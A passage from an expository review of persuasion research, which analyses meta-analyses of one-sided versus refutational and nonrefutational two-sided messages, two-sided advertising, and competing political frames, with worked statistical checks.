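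The evidence on simple acknowledgement is harder to reconcile. Hass and Linder found that it could help, while the elaboration likelihood model gives informed opponents a reason to treat it as one more point against the claim. With three versions of the message and two kinds of audience, Hass and Linder's third experiment had only about 25 students per group, and each of these studies covered very few topics. Reviewers who pooled many experiments would have a better chance of separating the explanations, since they predict advantages for different messages and different audiences:

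| Explanation | Refutational compared with one-sided | Nonrefutational compared with one-sided | Where two-sided messages should do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Little or no advantage at first, but better after an attack | No clear prediction | Among people who agree and will later hear the other side |
| Discounting | Better, because the author seems more credible | Better if the author seems candid, worse if the author seems to have no answer | Among people who know the objections, including most opponents |
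| Elaboration likelihood model | Better if people think carefully and the answers are strong | Worse if people think carefully, possibly better if they don't | Among informed people who disagree |
| Arguing back | Better for familiar objections that the author answers well, worse for new ones | Better for familiar objections, worse for new ones | Among people with objections already in mind, whether or not credibility changes |

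## The meta-analyses of 1987 to 1999

By the mid-1980s there were enough experiments on sidedness for reviewers to pool them. Sally Jackson and Mike Allen, two communication researchers, did so in a paper for a 1987 conference in Montreal. They concluded that refutational two-sided messages persuaded more than one-sided messages, and nonrefutational two-sided messages persuaded less. Allen published an analysis of 26 studies in 1991, and Daniel O'Keefe covered 107 in 1999. Both found the same order of persuasiveness, though O'Keefe disputed how Allen had sorted some of the messages.

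### Allen's 26 studies

Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, wanted to test two of the explanations from the previous decades. He predicted from the elaboration likelihood model that which message worked better would depend on whether the audience already favoured the conclusion. He also predicted, from the discounting hypothesis, that two-sided messages would generally do better because audiences distrust an author who leaves out the other side.

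A study was usable if it compared the two kinds of message, measured attitudes and reported enough statistics to work out a correlation. Allen sorted the studies by whether the two-sided message answered its objections and by whether the audience was favourable to begin with. He then averaged the correlations, weighting each study by its number of participants:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum N_i r_i}{\sum N_i}$$

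The 26 studies had 7,547 participants. The last column below converts each average into the number of readers per 100 who would score above the overall median, as in the coffee example.

| Studies | Average *r* | Two-sided readers against one-sided readers |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | .041 | 52 against 48 |
| Refutational messages (19 studies) | .076 | 54 against 46 |
| Nonrefutational messages (6 studies) | −.060 | 47 against 53 |
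| Favourable audiences | .002 | 50 against 50 |
| Unfavourable audiences | .082 | 54 against 46 |

The refutational and nonrefutational groups account for 25 of the 26 studies. The overall average of .041 combines a positive effect for refutational messages with a negative effect for nonrefutational ones, so it describes neither group. It is positive because three times as many researchers had tested refutational messages as nonrefutational ones.

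We can use the formula to check the blended average. Allen's six nonrefutational studies had a reported total of 1,819 participants, so they contribute 1,819 × −.060, or about −109, to the numerator. If the remaining 5,728 participants had averaged .076, they would contribute about 435. Adding the two and dividing by 7,547 gives .043, close to the reported .041.

In the scanned article, the sample sizes in the six nonrefutational rows add up to 1,699, not 1,819. With those rows, the formula gives an average of about −.07, and its numerator is about −119 instead of −109. Another 120 people with an *r* of roughly .08 would account for both differences. A single wrong sample size, in a row where the two-sided message did better, could therefore explain the mismatch, and it might be a printing or scanning error.

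The discrepancy matters little, because both averages favour the one-sided message. Allowing only for chance differences between participants, the 95% confidence interval is about −.11 to −.01 for the reported average and −.12 to −.02 for the average calculated from the scanned rows. The small number of studies is a bigger problem. If the true effects varied from study to study with a standard deviation of .10, the interval around −.060 would run from about −.15 to .03, so the six studies could not rule out that mentioning an objection without answering it makes no difference on average.

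### Whether the audience's attitude mattered

To decide whether the studies agreed with each other, Allen used a rule of thumb from the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt. Results vary by chance even if every study has the same true effect, and the chance variance is approximately

$$\frac{(1-\bar r^2)^2}{\bar N - 1}$$

where *N̄* is the average number of participants per study. If chance accounts for at least 75% of the variance the reviewer observes, the reviewer treats the studies as agreeing and blames the rest on imperfections such as unreliable attitude scales. If chance accounts for less, the reviewer looks for a moderator.

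Allen's studies averaged 290 participants, which gives a chance variance of about .0034, or a standard deviation of just under .06. Under the 75% rule, an observed standard deviation above about .07 would therefore be a reason to look for a moderator. The rule allows larger real differences among small studies, because they vary more by chance and a quarter of their total variance is therefore larger.

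By this approach, a moderator should sort the studies into groups that have different averages and that each vary less than the whole set. Allen accepted refutation as a moderator. He rejected audience favourability because the studies still varied too much after he sorted them by audience. He concluded that the findings fitted the discounting hypothesis and not the elaboration likelihood model.

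Favourability could fail that test and still be a moderator, because a lot of variation could remain for other reasons, for instance if both audience groups contained a mixture of refutational and nonrefutational messages. The averages do differ in the direction the 1949 rule predicts. Two-sided messages had an advantage of .082 with unfavourable audiences and .002 with favourable ones.

We can trust that gap of .08 more if it comes from many studies with similar results. Suppose each audience group had eight studies and 2,000 participants. If the true effect were the same in all the studies within a group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about .02 to .14, and favourability would seem to matter. If the true effects instead had a standard deviation of .10, the interval would run from about −.04 to .20, which includes zero. Allen had few studies and they varied, so his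 data are weak evidence for or against the rule.

Even if the averages are right, they support only half of the rule. They show an advantage for two-sided messages with people who disagree, but no advantage for either kind with people who already agree, so a speaker who always gave both sides would lose nothing. Allen's averages also imply a gap of only about 8 points between people who disagree and people who agree, far smaller than the 41 points among the men in the Army experiment.

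His choice between the two theories is harder to defend. Weston's version of discounting also implies that two-sided messages should work best on opponents, so a finding that favourability makes no difference would be awkward for both theories. The discounting hypothesis is also about trust in the author, but Allen's averages measure only how far attitudes moved. Attitudes could move for many reasons, so the averages can't show that trust was responsible.

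### What counts as an answer

The difference between refutational and nonrefutational messages became the main finding of this research, and that finding depends heavily on how reviewers classified the messages. They could easily classify a message that named an objection and gave reasons to reject it, but advertisements were much harder to classify.

Stanchi describes the dispute over whether two advertisements were refutational. One, for VIT toothpaste, admitted that buyers might not like its colour but promised that they would love the taste. Allen classified it as refutational, but O'Keefe objected in a 1993 critique because the advertisement doesn't answer the complaint about the colour. Researchers also disagreed about an advertisement for Crick beer, which conceded that the beer had more calories than its rivals and cost a lot, but claimed that it was more enjoyable to drink. Stanchi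 thinks both advertisements contain some refutation because each could imply that the drawback hardly matters next to the benefit, and the beer's high price might even appeal to people who care about status.

But an advertisement for a third product, Shield toothpaste, followed the same pattern, saying that Shield was only about average at whitening teeth but that people preferred its taste. Both Allen and O'Keefe called it nonrefutational. The VIT advertisement had persuaded more than its one-sided version, whereas the Shield advertisement had persuaded less than its one-sided version.

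So Allen counted a successful advertisement as refutational and a similar but unsuccessful one as nonrefutational. Nothing suggests that he did this because of the results. The choice would still have widened the gap between the two categories, and with only six nonrefutational studies the effect could be large. If one study of 200 people with an *r* of .20 belonged in the nonrefutational group instead, that group's average would move from −.060 to about −.03. A reviewer can prevent this problem by having people classify the messages without knowing how each one did.

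The medium may be another reason why similar advertisements had different effects. Stanchi notes that the VIT and Crick advertisements were in print and the Shield one was on television, where viewers have less time to think about what an admission implies about the advertiser.

Outside advertising, the nonrefutational category had a different problem because some of its two-sided messages combined a case for a position with a case against it. Hilyard's dissertation, which supplied one of Allen's six nonrefutational results, tested an analogy between persuasive messages and the reward schedules psychologists use to study learning. Its longer one-sided message had 34 statements in favour of a position, and its two-sided message had 17 in favour and 17 against. Stanchi gives Ralph Rosnow's 1968 experiment on college fraternities as an example of a nonrefutational message. Rosnow made the two-sided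 version by joining a message that supported fraternities to one that criticised them.

Both of these messages are closer to double consultancy than to a leaflet that argues for coffee and then admits a drawback. Half the material argues for the opposite conclusion, and no author weighs the two halves or says which is stronger. Readers would probably not move as far towards the favourable side as people who had read only favourable arguments, so a negative *r* in such a study is little evidence about whether an author should make a concession.

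Hilyard's design also shows how little a single study of this kind can settle. The three groups, initially favourable, neutral or opposed, each had 128 people spread over eight messages, or 16 per message. Comparing the 34 favourable statements with the even mixture therefore involves 96 people across all three groups. With a sample that size, chance alone could easily shift *r* by .20 in either direction.

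### Three forms in the same experiments

Allen's averages of .076 and −.060 came from different sets of studies, each comparing one form of two-sided message with a one-sided message. The refutational studies may have differed from the others in their topics, audiences or quality of writing, so comparing the two forms with each other requires assuming that such differences don't matter.

Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, avoided that assumption. They ran new experiments that compared all three forms directly, to test the order Jackson and Allen had found in 1987. Refutational messages again persuaded most, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones.

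Allen and colleagues also used 17 different messages. Most earlier experimenters had written only one or two sets, so their results, like those of the Army's broadcasts, might not have applied to other texts. Using more messages allowed Allen and colleagues to check whether the order depended on the text, and they reported that the effects were consistent.

This is better evidence for the order than the six nonrefutational studies in the 1991 review, but it is less convincing as evidence that the order holds everywhere. Messages that one team writes for one purpose are likely to resemble each other more than messages from different laboratories do. Detecting inconsistency also takes many people per message. If 50 people read two versions of a message, *r* has a standard error of about .14. Real differences of .05 or .10 between messages would then be very hard to detect, though they would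 be as large as the average effects in Allen's review.

Allen returned to the subject in a chapter of a 1998 book on meta-analyses of persuasion. According to Stanchi, the chapter describes an account in which people think harder about a message if they find its source credible. This account combines the two theories that Allen had treated as rivals in 1991. In it, a credible source persuades people only if the arguments are also good enough.

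### O'Keefe's 107 studies

O'Keefe's 1999 review, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, drew on 107 studies with 20,111 participants. He later summarised its main results in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. Refutational two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages across 42 studies (average *r* = .08), while nonrefutational two-sided messages were less persuasive than one-sided messages across 65 studies (average *r* = −.05).

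The second figure is the more important because it rests on more than ten times as many studies as Allen's −.060. If the true effects had a standard deviation of .10, the confidence interval around an average of −.05 from 65 studies of typical size would run from about −.08 to −.02. With Allen's six studies, the same variation left open the possibility of no effect.

The overall average *r* fell from .041 in Allen's meta-analysis to −.002 (confidence interval −.035 to .030) in O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis of the 107 studies, because the mix of studies changed. The averages for each form changed little, from .076 to .08 for refutational messages and from −.060 to −.05 for nonrefutational ones. But Allen's set had 19 refutational studies and 6 nonrefutational ones, while O'Keefe's had 42 and 65. Weighting O'Keefe's two averages by the number of studies gives (42 × .08 − 65 × .05)/107 = .001,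 close to the reanalysis's figure.

"Do two-sided messages persuade more?" therefore has no useful general answer. The average depends on how many researchers happened to test each kind.

Effects this small also help to explain why Weston, reviewing the experiments one by one in 1967, found them contradictory. The studies in O'Keefe's set had an average of 188 participants. If the true *r* is .08, a study of that size has only about a one in five chance of a statistically significant result, and about a one in seven chance of pointing in the wrong direction. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that researchers need 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an *r* of .10. For .08 they would need about 1,200. Even if every audience had responded the same way, a reviewer who counted significant results would have seen few of them, with some in each direction. But chance doesn't explain all of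 the disagreement, because O'Keefe and Hoeken also found that the true effects differ a great deal between studies, with a 95% prediction interval from about −.28 to .27.

O'Keefe put the .08 in context by comparing it with other ways of arguing more openly:

| Choice of message | Studies | Average advantage (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion instead of leaving it unstated | 17 | .10 |
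| Making a recommendation more specific | 18 | .10 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | .07 |
| Spelling out the supporting arguments more fully | 18 | .14 |
| Refuting objections instead of ignoring them | 42 | .08 |

O'Keefe asked whether speakers have to choose between arguing responsibly and arguing persuasively. Scholars of argumentation hold that people who make a claim have a duty to defend it against objections. He concluded that this duty does not conflict with persuasion, because speakers who refute objections generally persuade more people than speakers who ignore them. Speakers who mention objections without refuting them also fail in this duty, and they persuade fewer people.

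The conclusion holds for the messages in these experiments, but refuting an objection is a weak standard of responsible argument, because the writer chooses which objection to answer. A message that refutes a feeble objection and one that honestly deals with the strongest objection both count as refutational, and O'Keefe's average doesn't separate them. Hass and Linder had shown that a poor answer to an objection can backfire, so quality matters to some extent, but many answers could still be convincing and wrong.

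The order of the arguments in a message also seems to matter. Stanchi reports that in O'Keefe's data, two-sided messages did worst when all the refutation came at the beginning, and best when the author mixed it with the supporting arguments. When the supporting arguments all came first, neither kind of two-sided message had an advantage over a one-sided message. An earlier textbook by O'Keefe had recommended putting the supporting arguments first, based on a few studies.

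O'Keefe's result seems to conflict with Hass and Linder's third experiment, in which students who already had objections in mind responded best when the message acknowledged them at the start. Both findings may be right. Acknowledging an objection takes a sentence, whereas a full refutation at the start makes readers wait for any reason to agree. Pooled studies also mix audiences who know the objections with audiences who don't, and Hass and Linder found opposite results for the two groups. The studies O'Keefe compared differed in more than the order of their arguments, so his result is a reasonable guide for writers but doesn't show that order was the cause.

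### Persuasion and credibility in advertising and elsewhere

O'Keefe analysed credibility separately from persuasion, and advertisements separately from messages on political and social subjects such as antismoking campaigns, election candidates and the status of Tibet. The separation matters most for nonrefutational messages.

In advertising, nonrefutational messages, which mention an objection without answering it, made their source seem more credible than one-sided messages did, but they were not reliably more or less persuasive. On other subjects, such as policy, they were less persuasive than one-sided messages and did not reliably make their source seem more credible.

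Refutational messages showed the opposite pattern for credibility. According to Stanchi's summary of O'Keefe's results, communicators who answered objections seemed more credible than those who gave one-sided messages on political and social subjects, but not in advertising.

Much of this would make sense if people judge a source against what they expect from it. They expect an advertiser to praise the product, so an admission that the toothpaste is an odd colour surprises them and seems honest. If the advertiser then argues that the colour is fine, it sounds like a sales pitch again. People expect someone who argues about Tibet to know that there is another side, so that person gets no special credit for admitting it but does get credit for answering it, because an expert should have an answer.

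The coffee leaflet's unanswered remark about caffeine could therefore have different effects depending on who published the leaflet. The remark might make a coffee company seem more honest without selling more coffee, but in a public health agency's leaflet it might only make readers doubt that coffee counts.

These results fit fairly well with Weston's idea that mentioning an objection reduces agreement but makes the author look fairer. In advertising, the two effects could roughly cancel out. On other subjects, mentioning an objection still reduces agreement but doesn't make the author more credible.

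The seriousness of the objections may be part of the explanation, however. An advertiser selling toothpaste admits to small faults, such as the colour, whereas the opposing arguments in a political message are often the main reasons people disagree. Perhaps an unanswered objection makes a message slightly less persuasive if it is trivial and much less persuasive if it is serious, whatever the subject. To find out, researchers would have to vary the seriousness of the objection within advertisements and within political messages, but O'Keefe could only compare existing studies.

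"No reliable gain" in credibility means that the confidence interval around the average includes zero. There may still be a small gain, particularly if fewer studies measured credibility than persuasion. But the results do rule out a simple version of the discounting hypothesis, in which an author becomes more persuasive by becoming more credible. Advertisers who made admissions became more credible but no more persuasive. For refutational messages on political and social subjects, credibility and persuasion both rose, as discounting predicts, but the rise in credibility might not have caused the rise in persuasion. A good answer to an objection could make people more inclined to agree and, separately, more impressed with the author. If the typical gain in credibility is small, an experiment the size of Weston's, with 240 students, would often miss it.

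### Schooling, initial attitude and familiar objections

O'Keefe also examined whether the results depended on the audience's initial attitude, its schooling, or whether it already had objections in mind. The first two were the conditions in the 1949 rule, and Hass and Linder had stressed the third. None was a dependable moderator. How two-sided messages compared with one-sided ones depended instead on whether the two-sided message refuted the objections and whether it was an advertisement. Stanchi, summarising the wider literature for lawyers, likewise says that refutational messages do better whatever the audience's education, familiarity with the issue or initial attitude.

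*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes a parallel result from O'Keefe's review of messages that state their conclusion. The advantage of an explicit conclusion was about the same for more and less educated audiences, and for people who agreed and disagreed at the start, although one might expect clever or hostile listeners to resent a speaker who spells everything out.

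This is considerably better practical advice than the textbook rule. A speaker who has a good answer to an objection should usually raise the objection and answer it, whatever the audience's level of education. A speaker who has no answer, and is not selling something, will on average persuade more people by leaving the objection out. That second piece of advice is only about persuasion, since listeners most need to hear an objection when the speaker can't answer it.

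The finding is a weaker test of the old theories than it looks. A reviewer needs studies whose audiences differ in schooling to test it as a moderator, but the experiments of McGuire, Weston, Petty and Cacioppo, and Hass and Linder all used university students. A reviewer can learn little about people who left school early by comparing students at different universities. The Army's one-sided programme had also done better than the two-sided one only with men who both had little schooling and already agreed. A reviewer who compares all favourable audiences with all unfavourable ones, or all educated audiences with all less educated ones, could easily miss an effect confined to that combination.

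Familiarity with the objections is hard to code for a different reason. Hass and Linder, like Weston, controlled it by giving some students the objections in advance. But few experimenters asked what their audience knew, so a reviewer usually has to guess from the topic. If many of those guesses are wrong, two groups of studies that should differ will look alike. O’Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge more generally that reviewers mostly examine moderators they can easily code from a research report, and that subtler ones might matter.

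Where the experiments and the pooled studies disagree about familiarity, the experiments have the advantage of varying only one thing between groups, while the pooled studies cover many more topics. Together they suggest that whether an audience already knows the objections can matter a great deal for a particular message, as it did with civil defence, but that nobody has shown how to predict when it will from a general description of the audience.

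The same caution applies to initial attitude. In a study with a "favourable" audience, most people, but not all, already leaned towards the message's position. Hovland and colleagues compared men within the same audience who had heard the same broadcast, which isolates the effect of attitude better, but too few of their men initially agreed with the message. Later reviewers had thousands of participants but could compare only one study's audience with another's.

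## Advertising studies and the consistency of the effect, 2006 to 2021

In O'Keefe's 1999 review, advertisers who admitted a flaw gained credibility and were not reliably less persuasive. Marketing researchers had been studying two-sided advertisements since the 1970s, and most explained the results with attribution theory, which concerns how people decide why something happened.

### Why an admitted flaw is informative

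Buckley's Mixture, a leading Canadian cough syrup, used the slogan "It tastes awful. And it works." Cornelis (2013), in *Persuasive Effects of Two-Sided Social Marketing Messages*, gives it as an example of a nonrefutational message and describes how attribution theory would explain its appeal. People ask why an advertiser made a claim. They may see praise as just a way to sell syrup, but mentioning an awful taste doesn't help sell it, so honesty seems the more likely reason. They may then infer that the advertiser's other claims are honest too.

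The inference depends on how rarely less scrupulous advertisers admit flaws. Suppose that 50 of 100 advertisers are frank and the other 50 will write whatever sells. If 30 of the frank ones admit a flaw and only 5 of the others do, then 30 of the 35 who admit a flaw are frank, or 86%. Of the 65 who admit nothing, only 20 are frank, or 31%. A buyer who has a rough sense of these habits is right to trust the admission. But if the less scrupulous advertisers noticed this and began admitting flaws as often as the frank ones, the buyer would learn nothing from an admission, because half of the advertisers who made one would be frank, and so would half of those who didn't.

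The admission can also put buyers off, since some people won't buy a syrup that tastes awful. Suppose the praise in an advertisement is worth 10 points to a buyer who believes it and nothing to one who doesn't. With no admission, the praise is worth 31% of 10, or 3.1 points on average. With an admission, it is worth 8.6 points, minus the harm from the bad news. Admitting the flaw therefore helps the advertiser if the harm is less than 5.5 points.

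These invented numbers also show why the details of an admission should matter. A serious flaw could easily do more than 5.5 points of harm. Admitting a second flaw is harder to justify than admitting the first, because trust can rise only from 86% to 100%, which adds at most 1.4 points. If the law makes every advertiser print the flaw, printing it doesn't show frankness, so trust stays at 50% and the advertiser suffers the harm for much less benefit. If buyers already know about the flaw, the harm has been done and mentioning it adds almost none, much as Weston had argued about familiar objections.

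Sometimes the flaw even supports the main claim. People who believe that strong medicine tastes bad might take the taste of Buckley's as a sign that it works. Crowley and Hoyer (1994), in *An Integrative Framework for Understanding Two-Sided Persuasion*, included such links between attributes in their account of which flaws an advertiser should mention. They also tried to explain when an admission adds most to credibility, when it needs a refutation, how much negative information to include and where to put it.

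### Eisend's meta-analyses

Martin Eisend, a marketing researcher, pooled the experiments on two-sided advertising in a 2006 meta-analysis. Compared with one-sided advertisements, two-sided ones made their source more credible, prompted fewer negative thoughts, improved attitudes towards the brand and made people more willing to buy. Cornelis reports that Eisend also found a strong effect on how novel the advertisement seemed and how much attention people paid to it.

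Eisend also examined whether the results depended on the amount and importance of the negative information, its position in the advertisement, and whether the advertiser seemed to have disclosed it voluntarily. Amount and importance affect both the harm the information does and the credibility it adds. A trivial flaw, such as an unattractive box, does little harm but is also weak evidence of honesty. Voluntary disclosure mainly affects credibility. The effect of position is harder to predict, because a flaw in the first line may attract attention but also gives readers a reason to stop before they reach the benefits.

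The gain in attention can also work against the advertiser, because it should increase the effect of a damaging admission as well as that of a relevant argument. In an experiment on discouraging excessive sunbathing, Cornelis found that two-sided messages attracted more attention than one-sided messages and that people remembered more of their content. Arguments about appearance then worked better than arguments about health. In a second experiment, on physical exercise, health arguments worked better for people who cared more about their health, and appearance arguments worked better for people who cared more about how they looked.

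Kuster and Eisend note in *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* that people find the source of a two-sided message more credible but tend to like the message less. They point out that researchers had explained the first effect but not the second. People may like the message less because they generally give bad news more weight than good news. An advertiser who includes bad news could therefore gain trust but lose some goodwill.

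Eisend's results for brand attitude and buying intentions are more favourable to two-sided advertisements than O'Keefe's, although both reviewers found a gain in credibility. The difference may be partly statistical. O'Keefe and Hoeken left Eisend's data out of their own reanalysis because the list included several effect sizes from the same participants or the same pair of messages, for example when a study had measured attitude in two ways. If a reviewer enters 200 people twice, the calculation treats them as 400 independent participants. The standard error falls from about .07 to .05 even if the second scale adds no new information, and the study gets double weight in the average. Eisend's averages may therefore be less certain than they appear, and may lean towards studies that used more measures. This is a reason for caution about the size of the gains, but it doesn't show that two-sided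 advertising fails to increase sales.

### Testing the explanations

A year later, Eisend (2007), in *Understanding two-sided persuasion*, used meta-analysis and causal modelling to compare several explanations for the effects of two-sided advertising, including Crowley and Hoyer's framework. Each theory proposes a chain of causes, such as an admission making the advertiser seem honest, which then improves attitudes to the brand. A researcher can average the correlations between each pair of variables in the chain across many studies and check how well the proposed chain reproduces them.

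The simple model based on attribution theory applied widely, which supported its popularity with earlier researchers. Eisend could improve all the other models by adding routes to persuasion that need little thought. Argument quality mattered in the way one would expect of people who were thinking carefully, while people who were thinking less seemed to respond to the number of arguments.

This is better evidence for the role of credibility than Allen's comparison of attitude averages, because the model includes credibility itself. But experimenters randomly assign only who sees the admission, not who finds the advertiser credible. They can therefore be fairly confident that the admission causes any difference in credibility, but less sure that credibility then changes attitudes. People who already like the brand might rate its advertisements as more honest, which would produce the same correlation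 between credibility and attitude. Because several causal explanations can fit the same correlations, a good fit is only moderate support for attribution theory.

In *The Moderating Influence of Involvement on Two-Sided Advertising Effects*, Eisend (2013) used meta-analytic results and two experiments to investigate why studies of involvement, or how much the product matters to the person, had contradicted each other. Highly involved consumers responded to how negative the message was. Less involved consumers responded to the amount of information in it, and varying its negativity made no difference to them.

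Two people could react to the same advertisement for different reasons. Someone with a bad cough might think hard about whether the awful taste is worth putting up with, while someone leafing through a magazine might just notice how much detail the advertisement gives. This is a problem for experiments in which the two-sided version is longer, as it was in the Army's broadcasts. If uninvolved people are impressed by quantity, they may favour the longer message whether the extra material is an admission or more praise. Experimenters can avoid this by adding neutral or favourable material to the one-sided version until the lengths match.

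### Thirty message choices

Sidedness is one of many choices a writer makes in a persuasive message. O'Keefe and Hoeken wanted to know how much such choices matter and how dependable their effects are. They searched for meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message, and used the largest when several covered the same choice. This gave them 30 choices, 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. They reanalysed every set of effect sizes in the same way and added prediction intervals, which the original reviewers had mostly left out.

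For sidedness they used the 107 studies from O'Keefe's 1999 review, so the result published in 2021 contains no experiments from the intervening two decades. It also covers only persuasion, since they excluded outcomes such as credibility. This table compares sidedness with a few of the other choices:

| Message choice | Studies | Average *r* | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
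| Two sides instead of one | 107 | −.002 | −.035 to .030 | −.277 to .273 |
| Describing gains instead of losses | 165 | .016 | −.003 to .035 | −.149 to .180 |
| Telling a story instead of not telling one | 34 | .067 | .028 to .105 | −.107 to .237 |
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | 13 | .190 | .109 to .268 | −.084 to .437 |
| More evidence instead of less | 31 | .225 | .182 to .268 | .040 to .395 |

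Sidedness had the smallest average of all 30 choices. The median was about .10. The largest average was .287, for disrupt-then-reframe, in which the persuader says something slightly confusing and then gives a reason to agree. Only that technique and the use of more evidence had prediction intervals entirely above zero. Even strong arguments, which work better than weak ones on average, might do worse in a particular case.

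The average for sidedness is close to zero because O'Keefe's averages of .08 for refutational messages and −.05 for nonrefutational ones nearly cancel out. Hornik and Miniero (2010), in *A Comparative and Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Advertising Appeals*, weighted the same studies by number of participants and got averages of .07 and .03, ignoring the direction of the effect. In both cases, the larger number of nonrefutational studies offsets their smaller average effect.

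O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that all these figures compare one message with another and don't measure how persuasive either message is. For example, a reviewer who had only the difference between the Army's two broadcasts could not tell whether both had worked or both had failed.

### Forecasting one new message

The prediction interval is more useful than the confidence interval to someone writing a single leaflet. Using the same conversion to percentages as before, at the lower end of the prediction interval for sidedness, 64 of 100 readers of the one-sided version would score above the overall median, compared with 36 of 100 readers of the two-sided version. At the upper end, the figures would be reversed. The choice could therefore make a considerable difference to a particular leaflet, but the average effect doesn't indicate which version will do better.

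The formula for a prediction interval can be turned round to estimate how much the true effects differ between studies. Half the width of the interval is .275, the multiplier for 107 studies is about 1.98, and the standard error implied by the confidence interval is about .017, so

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{.275}{1.98}\right)^2 - .017^2} \approx .14$$

Even if more experiments reduced the standard error to zero, the prediction interval would still extend about .27 on either side of the average. To narrow it further, researchers would have to find out what makes the effects differ.

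Refutation is the best explanation so far, but it accounts for only part of the variation. The averages for refutational and nonrefutational messages differ by .13, and 39% of the studies tested refutational messages. The difference therefore explains a variance of about .39 × .61 × .13², or .004, out of a total of about .019, which is roughly a fifth. The share is about an eighth with Hornik and Miniero's averages, which are closer together.

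Removing that fifth leaves a standard deviation of about .12 within each kind of message. If the true effects vary equally in both groups, the separate prediction intervals would be roughly as follows:

| Compared with a one-sided message | Average *r* | Estimated 95% prediction interval | Chance that the next true effect has the same sign as the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | .08 | −.17 to .33 | About 3 in 4 |
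| Nonrefutational | −.05 | −.30 to .20 | About 2 in 3 |

The chances in the last column also assume that the true effects follow a bell curve. They are rough, but they are more useful to a forecaster than knowing only that an interval includes zero. An interval can include zero when the odds are even, as they are for two-sided messages in general, or clearly favour one side. Someone who writes 20 leaflets and answers a major objection in each could expect to improve about 15 and weaken about 5. Someone who writes only one should still answer the objection, but there is about a one in four chance that the one-sided version would have worked better.

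O'Keefe and Hoeken similarly suggest that writers "should play the odds" by choosing the form with the better average, and should expect a small advantage that won't always appear. They add that a small advantage can still be valuable, for instance in a close election or when a message reaches very many people.

A single experiment is even less predictable than these odds imply, because chance differences between participants also affect its result. With the variation estimated here, about three in ten refutational studies of the typical size would get a result in the wrong direction, compared with one in seven if the true effect never varied. Two researchers could therefore easily get opposite results without either making a mistake. O'Keefe and Hoeken say apparent failures to replicate should be routine in this field.

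O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether knowing more about the audience or the topic improves the forecast. They calculated separate averages for particular conditions, such as messages in print, wherever at least ten studies met the condition. Only 15 of the 30 message choices had enough studies for this. Of the 93 prediction intervals they obtained, 90 still included zero. They also examined pairs of conditions and obtained 214 intervals, 28 of them for sidedness. Only 3 of the 214 excluded zero, so at least 25 of the 28 for sidedness included it.

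For each of the 15 message choices, selecting the condition with the largest average effect typically raised *r* by only .06 over the general average. Selecting the condition with the most consistent effects typically narrowed the prediction interval from .52 to .40. But these more consistent conditions tended to have smaller average effects, so a writer who chose one for its reliability would usually give up some of the advantage.

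O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that the averages could be too high if researchers were less likely to report small effects. For sidedness, missing small effects could also make the prediction interval too wide, because the published results go in both directions and the unpublished ones would lie near the middle. The true effects might then be more consistent than they look, and the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided message would usually matter less.

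A prediction interval also applies only to a new study that resembles the old ones. It can guide someone writing another health leaflet or advertisement, but applying it to AI debate would require a separate argument that AI debate is similar enough to what those studies tested.

O'Keefe and Hoeken partly blame the field's confusion on experiments that used only one pair of messages. They compare this to testing whether men and women differ by studying one man and one woman. They recommend that researchers write several pairs for each experiment and treat the pairs as a sample, as they do with participants.

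## Competing advocates and deeply held attitudes, studied since 2007

In almost all the experiments on sidedness, a single author wrote both the case and the objection. On a contested public question, people usually hear the objection from someone who believes it and who may have a larger advertising budget than the other side. Many people also made up their minds long ago. Since 2007, political scientists and psychologists have run experiments with rival advocates and with people whose attitudes are hard to change.

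### Competing frames

A frame is a description of an issue that draws attention to one consideration, such as free speech or public safety. In *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman give an example from Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, who asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question began with the importance of free speech, but only 45% were when it began with the risk of violence.

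Each version of the question is much like a one-sided message, but people rarely hear only one frame. Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard both frames tended to choose the position that fitted their own values. A gap of 40 points between the versions therefore doesn't show that politicians could move public opinion almost at will.

Chong and Druckman examined this kind of competition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), in experiments about a hate group's rally and a proposal to manage urban growth. They first had one group rate how persuasive various arguments were. For the growth proposal, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour, the economic cost was a strong argument against, and the claim that voters weren't competent to decide such things was a weak argument against. Other participants then read different combinations of these arguments,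 and Chong and Druckman compared their support for the proposal with that of a control group.

A strong frame on its own changed people's opinions. Two opposing strong frames roughly cancelled out, leaving average support close to the control group's. When a weak frame competed with a strong one, people moved towards the strong frame's side, and the weak frame sometimes pushed them further that way. This resembles Hass and Linder's finding that a poor answer to an objection can strengthen resistance. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it.

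The average attitude can stay the same even when individual attitudes change a lot. If half the participants become 15 points more supportive and the other half 15 points less, the two halves end up 30 points further apart. Something like this could happen if people who hear both sides adopt the frame that suits their values, much as the men in the 1953 experiment seemed to become more partisan after reading a debate.

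Opposing frames can also cancel out without leading people to the correct answer. Chong and Druckman defined a strong frame as one that people found persuasive, and a persuasive argument can be false. Whether a city should limit its growth has no known correct answer, so nobody could check whether participants who read both frames judged the proposal better than those who read only one.

The timing of messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman ran two experiments in which some participants read opposing messages together and others read them days or weeks apart. One topic was the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that the United States passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Messages read together again cancelled each other out. When the messages came at different times, most people gave more weight to the more recent one, because the effect of the first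 had faded.

Suppose two opposing messages each move support by 10 points, and half of the first message's effect fades before the second arrives. Support then ends up 5 points on the second speaker's side, even though the arguments are equally strong and everyone has heard both.

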